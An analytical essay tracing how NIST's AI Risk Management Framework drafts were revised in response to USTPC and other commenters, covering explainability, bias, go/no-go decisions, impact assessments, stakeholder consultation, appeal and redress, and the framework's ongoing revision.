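NIST listed several ways in which risks "due to explainability" could arise: explanation methods may be unfaithful or inconsistent, people may wrongly infer how a model operates, "or the model is not operating as expected". USTPC pointed out that the last item does not belong in the list. If a landlord wrongly believes that a tenant-screening program ignores old evictions, the problem is a poor explanation. But if a bug makes the program double every applicant's rent, the fault is in the program, and a good explanation would reveal it.

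The mistake seems to have come from editing. In the October taxonomy, NIST had written that a risk may arise if people misunderstand a model's operation "and it does not operate as expected". That describes one situation, in which a model surprises people because they misunderstood it. By March NIST had changed the "and" to "or", which made the second half a separate risk.

NIST removed the malfunction example in August, so this comment also counts as adopted. The March draft already covered the other half of USTPC's point, that explainability should help to reveal problems, by saying that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor. But NIST deleted the whole list, including the two good examples, and Section 3.5 of version 1.0 no longer warns that an explanation may be unfaithful to the model. This is a loss, since a plausible but false explanation can be worse than none.

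On bias, USTPC complained that NIST had named three categories (systemic, computational and human) as if they explained themselves. NIST added explanations in August and refined two of the names for version 1.0. In the case of a screening tool that does learn from data, they work roughly as follows:

- **Systemic bias** comes from institutions and society. If landlords in a city have long filed for eviction more readily against one group, the records will reflect that even if every entry is correct.
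- **Computational and statistical bias** often comes from unrepresentative samples. A model that has seen few self-employed tenants may misjudge them.
- **Human-cognitive bias** concerns how people interpret the output or fill in missing information, as when a landlord treats a borderline score as proof that someone won't pay.

NIST notes that each kind can occur without any prejudice or discriminatory intent. This request counts as adopted, but USTPC was again not the only commenter to raise the issue. Avanade had asked NIST to define bias and to say whether it meant unfair, unlawful or unintentional bias. NIST still doesn't quite answer that question. It says that bias is broader than demographic balance and representative data, and that it isn't always negative. NIST could also add the explanations easily, since the March draft had already referred readers to a separate NIST publication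 on bias.

### Trust and risk

USTPC objected to a clause in NIST's initial draft, which stated that trustworthiness and risk are "inversely related", so that raising one helps to lower the other. USTPC called this too reductionist and said that it sidestepped the distinction between subjective perception and objective measurement.

Avanade disputed the same clause for two reasons. It argued that an organisation can increase trust by communicating better, without making the system safer. It also argued that riskier systems, such as driverless vehicles, should have to be more trustworthy, so risk and trustworthiness might rise together.

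Neither objection quite refutes what NIST wrote. Better communication increases trust, but NIST was writing about trustworthiness, meaning whether a system deserves trust. The point about driverless vehicles concerns how trustworthy a system needs to be, not how trustworthy it is. A car with better brakes is still more trustworthy and less risky than the same car with worse ones.

USTPC's version is harder to dismiss because NIST's draft made perception part of trustworthiness. The draft described socio-technical characteristics partly by how people perceive a system, and said that explainability refers to "the user's perception of how the model works". If trustworthiness depends partly on perception, a company can improve it by changing what people believe, without reducing the risk.

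NIST softened the claim in August and again in January. Version 1.0 says only that approaches that enhance trustworthiness "can reduce negative AI risks". NIST also dropped the sentence that tied explainability to the user's perception, but it did not add the distinction USTPC wanted, so the comment counts as partly adopted.

The old confusion also reappears in section 3.4 of version 1.0, where NIST added the claim that transparency "increases confidence in the AI system" by promoting understanding. Whether it does depends on what people learn. A landlord who learns that a screening tool regularly mixes up applicants with the same name should become less confident in it, even though the transparency has worked as intended. The claim is still in the web edition of the chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which now carries a notice that a revised version is in progress.

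## Who decides whether a system should be built, and what say do affected people get?

Under version 1.0 of the framework, the organisation that builds or deploys a system decides whether to go ahead with it. NIST made that decision more explicit after USTPC's comments, but did not add the separate ethical judgement the committee wanted. Affected people gained a way to report problems and appeal results, though they have no guaranteed part in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

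### Ruling out a use before assessing its risks

A risk assessment estimates how likely harms are and how bad they would be, so that an organisation can reduce them or weigh them against the benefits. USTPC wanted an ethical evaluation before this assessment, one that could end the project. It wrote that risk management is sometimes moot because societal values "may militate from the outset against the proposed use case".

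The committee gave no example, but a city might want software that predicts which residents will join a protest. A risk assessment might find that the predictions are often wrong, that the data could leak, and that most of the errors concern one neighbourhood. Engineers can work on all of these problems. But if the objection is that a city should not predict this at all, making the software more accurate makes it worse.

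The city could record this objection as a risk in its assessment, as "residents stay away from protests", because NIST counts harm to groups and society as risk and mentions threats to civil liberties. But a large enough benefit can outweigh a harm in a cost-benefit comparison, and USTPC wanted some objections to be final. It did not explain which ones, or who would speak for society's values. NIST had noted in the initial draft that there is "no objective standard for ethical values".

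USTPC made this argument in a comment on page 7 of the initial draft, where NIST discussed systems that present unacceptable risks. The committee saw a "chicken and egg scenario" in which a team must develop and assess a system to learn that the system should not have been developed.

That reading of the passage is too harsh. NIST had written that the question in such cases is whether a system "should be designed, developed, or deployed at all". A team can ask that before there is anything to test, and the city could work out who might misuse its protest predictions without writing any code.

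The objection fits another part of the same draft better, where NIST made "whether the AI is the right tool" the first outcome under Manage, after Map and Measure. USTPC called this order counterintuitive because the question belongs early in development. A team working through the tables in order would have measured its system before asking whether AI was the right tool, although NIST did mention an initial decision about appropriateness under Map and allowed organisations to perform the functions in any order.

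NIST dropped the page 7 passage in August. It also dropped a remark from the fairness section that "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence", even if the system satisfies the fairness measures. That remark came close to the committee's view, and version 1.0 has no equivalent.

### The decision to proceed in version 1.0

Organisations that complete the Map function should know enough to make "an initial go/no-go decision" about designing, developing or deploying a system. NIST added this decision in the second draft and the word "initial" in January. The decision largely addresses the complaint about order, because a team can complete Map before it designs anything.

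The later check remains in MANAGE 1.1, under which organisations determine whether a system achieves its purposes and whether its development or deployment should proceed. MANAGE 1.1 no longer mentions whether AI is the right tool, but organisations consider "viable non-AI alternative systems" under MANAGE 2.1. The March wording was only "viable alternative systems", which could have meant a different AI model.

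In section 3, NIST makes it the "joint responsibility of all AI actors" to determine whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool. Actors who share a responsibility can easily pass it to each other. For example, the protest software's vendor could argue that the city knows its own residents, and the city could argue that the vendor knows what the software is fit for.

NIST's firmest instruction, in section 1.2.3, is that organisations should safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risk, for example because it is already causing severe harm, "until risks can be sufficiently managed". This is useful for a dangerous product, but it applies only once work has begun, and "until" makes the halt temporary. The instruction is closer to a chicken-and-egg rule than the passage USTPC criticised.

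In March, NIST had already raised the question of whether a system should be built at all, so the request for a decision on this counts as already present. Version 1.0 is more specific about when to ask the question.

NIST did less to meet the ethical part of the request. Its initial draft suggested analyzing "benefits, costs, and risks" to judge whether AI is appropriate, and USTPC objected that this was purely technocratic. NIST kept the sentence in August and deleted it in January. But section 3 of version 1.0 still bases the decision to commission or deploy a system on its trustworthiness characteristics and its relative "risks, impacts, costs, and benefits".

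NIST did make some room for values:

- Under MAP 1.1, organisations now document the laws, norms and expectations that apply where they will use the system.
- Outside groups, including advocacy organisations and affected communities, can set ethical boundaries for AI. The March draft mentioned only technical and legal ones.
- NIST acknowledges that analysing a trade-off does not settle it, because the answer depends on "the values at play".

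NIST therefore partly adopted the comment on technocratic terms. The city could reject the protest software for offending local norms, or document those norms and go ahead with the software. NIST did not adopt the point that ethical evaluation is distinct from risk assessment and can make it unnecessary.

### What teams can challenge

Several of USTPC's comments on the draft's tables concerned the same decision from inside the organisation.

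| Subject | Initial draft | USTPC's comment | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | "Benefits of the AI system outweigh the risks" | Reads as an assumption, not an outcome | Removed; MANAGE 1.1 leaves open whether to proceed |
| Documenting impacts | Teams "are encouraged to consider and document" them | Sounds optional | GOVERN 4.2: teams "document the risks and potential impacts" |
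| Challenging the work | Teams "actively challenge and question steps" in design and development | Does not cover questioning the project itself | GOVERN 4.1: practices foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset" |
| After deployment | Plans to "sustain the value of the AI system" | Maintaining the risk posture is more to the point | MANAGE 2.2: mechanisms to "sustain the value of deployed AI systems" |

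NIST adopted the first two comments. The change to GOVERN 4.2 is small but useful, because an organisation can no longer claim to have achieved the outcome by encouraging documentation if its teams produce none.

On the third, NIST moved in the opposite direction. USTPC wanted teams to be able to question a whole project. It had apparently overlooked that the next category in the initial March draft largely provided for this, by calling for processes to "empower teams to make decisions about if and how to develop" systems. In August, NIST removed both this power and the practice of challenging individual steps. An engineer who thinks that protest prediction is wrong could have cited the March draft to demand a say in the decision. Under the August draft she can cite only a mindset, which is little help if her manager doesn't share it.

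Under GOVERN 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. This may help when responsibility shared across a team would leave nobody accountable. But the March draft already gave executives ultimate responsibility alongside the teams' power, so NIST could have kept both. The request counts as not adopted, and the final wording is weaker than the wording the committee criticised.

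USTPC also thought that the second outcome on harms was written as if the decision to build the system had already been made. The go/no-go decision partly addresses this concern, although MAP 5 still starts from a proposed system and its expected use.

Two comments on the framework's structure were more successful. The committee wanted details of a system's operational context moved from the category on classifying systems to the one on context. NIST removed them from the classification category, and MAP 1.1 covers the settings in which people will use the system. The committee also pointed out that the Map function involved assessing risks with data that came only from the Measure function. NIST changed "assessed" to "characterized" in the MAP 5 heading on impacts, but MAP 5.1 still includes likelihood and magnitude, so the two functions still overlap.

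### Business value and enterprise risk

The committee objected to the phrase "sustain the value", arguing that an outcome in a risk management framework should be about keeping risk under control. NIST kept the phrase but removed the description of the plans as "both performance and control-related", which was the part of the sentence closest to USTPC's concern.

In NIST's defence, the category covers benefits as well as harms, and a system that stops working may hurt the people who depend on it. MANAGE 2.3 also covers responding to newly discovered risks, and MANAGE 2.4 covers switching systems off. The wording of MANAGE 2.2 is still unfortunate, because the city could satisfy it by keeping its protest predictions accurate. NIST did not adopt the committee's comment.

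A similar problem arises with enterprise risk management (ERM), an organisation's process for handling all its risks, such as fraud, lawsuits and cyberattacks. In March, NIST had advised organisations to fold AI risks into ERM. USTPC did not object, and even wanted ERM integration added to the first category under Govern. But it warned that ERM processes may not suit the normative questions AI raises, and might have to change.

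Avanade raised a related concern in its notes on the March draft, that companies design enterprise risk management to find risks to the company, so their risk registers could omit harms to the public. The city's register would probably list a lawsuit and bad press, but it would not include residents who stay at home unless somebody thought to ask about them.

In Section 1.2.4 of version 1.0, NIST keeps its earlier recommendation to integrate AI risks into enterprise risk management (ERM) for efficiency and a more coherent result. NIST did not adopt the two proposed additions. GOVERN 1 does not mention ERM, and NIST gives no advice on adapting ERM to ethical questions.

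The concern is still current. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin of 22 October, introduced draft guidance on including technology risks in enterprise risk management. Organisations would describe these risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so they could be compared with other risks. This helps a board decide where to spend money, but it restates harm to outsiders as harm to the organisation.

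Baeza-Yates and colleagues had also asked NIST to align the framework with other frameworks, because AI and business intelligence (the analysis of company data) share risks such as the unsafe use of large datasets. Fitting well with other risk management was already on NIST's list of aims, which NIST says dates from the beginning of its work. Version 1.0 refers organisations to NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks.

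### Looking at a system from the outside

USTPC especially recommended algorithmic impact assessments. According to both ACM filings, these resemble risk assessments but focus more on effects on individuals and society than on risks "as perceived by those developing and deploying" the system.

The tenant-screening vendor's risk assessment might cover error rates, lawsuits and lost customers. An impact assessment would start with the applicants, and might include what happens if every landlord in a city buys the same program. Someone with one old eviction filing could then be unable to rent anywhere in the city, a harm that no single landlord would notice.

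NIST partly adopted the request for impact assessments. It did not mention them by name in March, but it added them to the second draft, and version 1.0 notes that they can help people understand potential harms in specific contexts. MAP 5 includes much of what an impact assessment would involve. Organisations characterise the impacts on individuals, groups, communities and society, using sources such as public incident reports and feedback from outside the team. However, no numbered outcome specifically calls for an impact assessment, and the organisation can still do all the assessing itself.

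### Consulting affected people

NIST's concept paper named people whom AI might harm as a fourth audience for the framework. Baeza-Yates and colleagues called for requirements to involve these communities in identifying risks. USTPC went further and recommended involving them from design and testing through reevaluation and maintenance.

NIST gives affected people an advisory role in version 1.0. They belong to a separate audience that "informs the primary audience" of designers, deployers and evaluators. After August, NIST added members of affected communities to an appendix's list of those who take part in design, which comes closest to what USTPC wanted. NIST also added affected communities to MEASURE 1.2, on reports of errors, and to the new MANAGE 4.3, under which organisations tell them about incidents.

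Elsewhere, NIST loosened the wording between August and January. It had written that Map "necessitates" engagement with outsiders, and changed this to "is enhanced by". GOVERN 5.1 had covered feedback from "external stakeholders" but now covers feedback from people "external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system", which includes employees in other departments of the same organization, such as marketing.

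MEASURE 1.3 changed in the same way. Under the August draft, organisations were to consult affected communities in support of assessments. In version 1.0, they do so "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Some limit is reasonable, since a spam filter shouldn't require a public meeting. But the need for consultation now depends on how much risk the organisation will accept, rather than directly on how much harm other people could suffer. NIST partly adopted the requests for involvement.

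### Appeal and redress

The two filings also asked for ways for people to question a decision and obtain redress. An appeal gets the decision reviewed, while redress puts right the harm it did. For example, a tenant who wins her appeal after the flat has gone to someone else has had the decision reviewed but has not received redress.

NIST's March draft already included "appeal and override" among the mechanisms for monitoring deployed systems, so USTPC's comments on that draft did not introduce appeal. The phrase is now in MANAGE 4.1. The seven experts have a slightly better claim to have influenced the addition of appeal, because the list of lifecycle activities they quoted from the earlier concept paper included user feedback and override but not appeal.

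The March wording, however, covered only "user feedback", which left out rejected rental applicants because the user of a tenant-screening program is the landlord. In January, NIST added them through MEASURE 3.3, under which end users "and impacted communities" can report problems and appeal outcomes. Organisations also use these reports to evaluate the system. This is a real improvement for rejected applicants, although NIST doesn't specify who hears the appeal or how quickly.

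Redress remains marginal, though NIST notes, as it did in March, that it often requires transparency, and added "processes for redress and response" to an appendix on testing tasks. None of the numbered outcomes includes redress or gives a rejected applicant a way to ask how the program reached its decision. NIST partly adopted the combined request for inquiry and redress. Congress had not asked for redress, so the commenters may have had some influence on its inclusion, but MEASURE 3.3 was added only after a later round of comments in which ACM did not take part.

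### Who sets the risk tolerance

USTPC praised the March draft for including stakeholder engagement in the category on context. It asked NIST to extend that engagement to two other outcomes in the category, establishing a system's purpose and determining risk tolerances, but NIST did not do so for either. The March draft had said "Risk tolerances are determined", without saying whose. NIST changed this to "Organizational risk tolerances" in August, and MAP 1.5 keeps that wording.

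Part 1 changed in the same direction. In March, NIST wrote that organisations, communities or regulators, among others, could establish the policies and norms that set risk thresholds. In version 1.0, such policies and norms can only "influence" risk tolerance.

Baeza-Yates and colleagues had suggested that NIST offer a standard process for documenting how organisations incorporate stakeholders' views on acceptable risk. NIST did not adopt this either. The omission matters more because MEASURE 1.3 lets an organisation's own risk tolerance determine how much it consults affected people. A landlord with a high tolerance for wrongly rejecting applicants can conclude that there is little need to consult them, though they are the people most likely to tell him that his tolerance is too high.

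### The revision now under way

NIST is revising the framework and may change some of these provisions. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change. NIST (2026) listed the task in a March briefing but had not released a new text by early December.

The words "misinformation" and "climate change" don't appear in Version 1.0, so the passages on DEI are the most obvious candidates for removal. The heading of GOVERN 3 prioritizes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and MAP 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. Removing these passages would weaken one source of outside perspectives on whether to build a system. The climate instruction, if read broadly, could also apply to MEASURE 2.12, which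 covers environmental impact.

The provisions on affected people look safer, though NIST could still change them. In March 2022, the heading of GOVERN 5 referred to "diversity, equity, inclusion, accessibility, and cultural considerations" from potentially affected communities. NIST replaced that heading in August 2022, so GOVERN 5 now contains none of the targeted terms. MEASURE 3.3 and MANAGE 4.1, which cover appeals, don't contain them either.

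The revised framework may also have a new name. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST's general page on AI is already titled *Super intelligence* (2017, the date of the original page).
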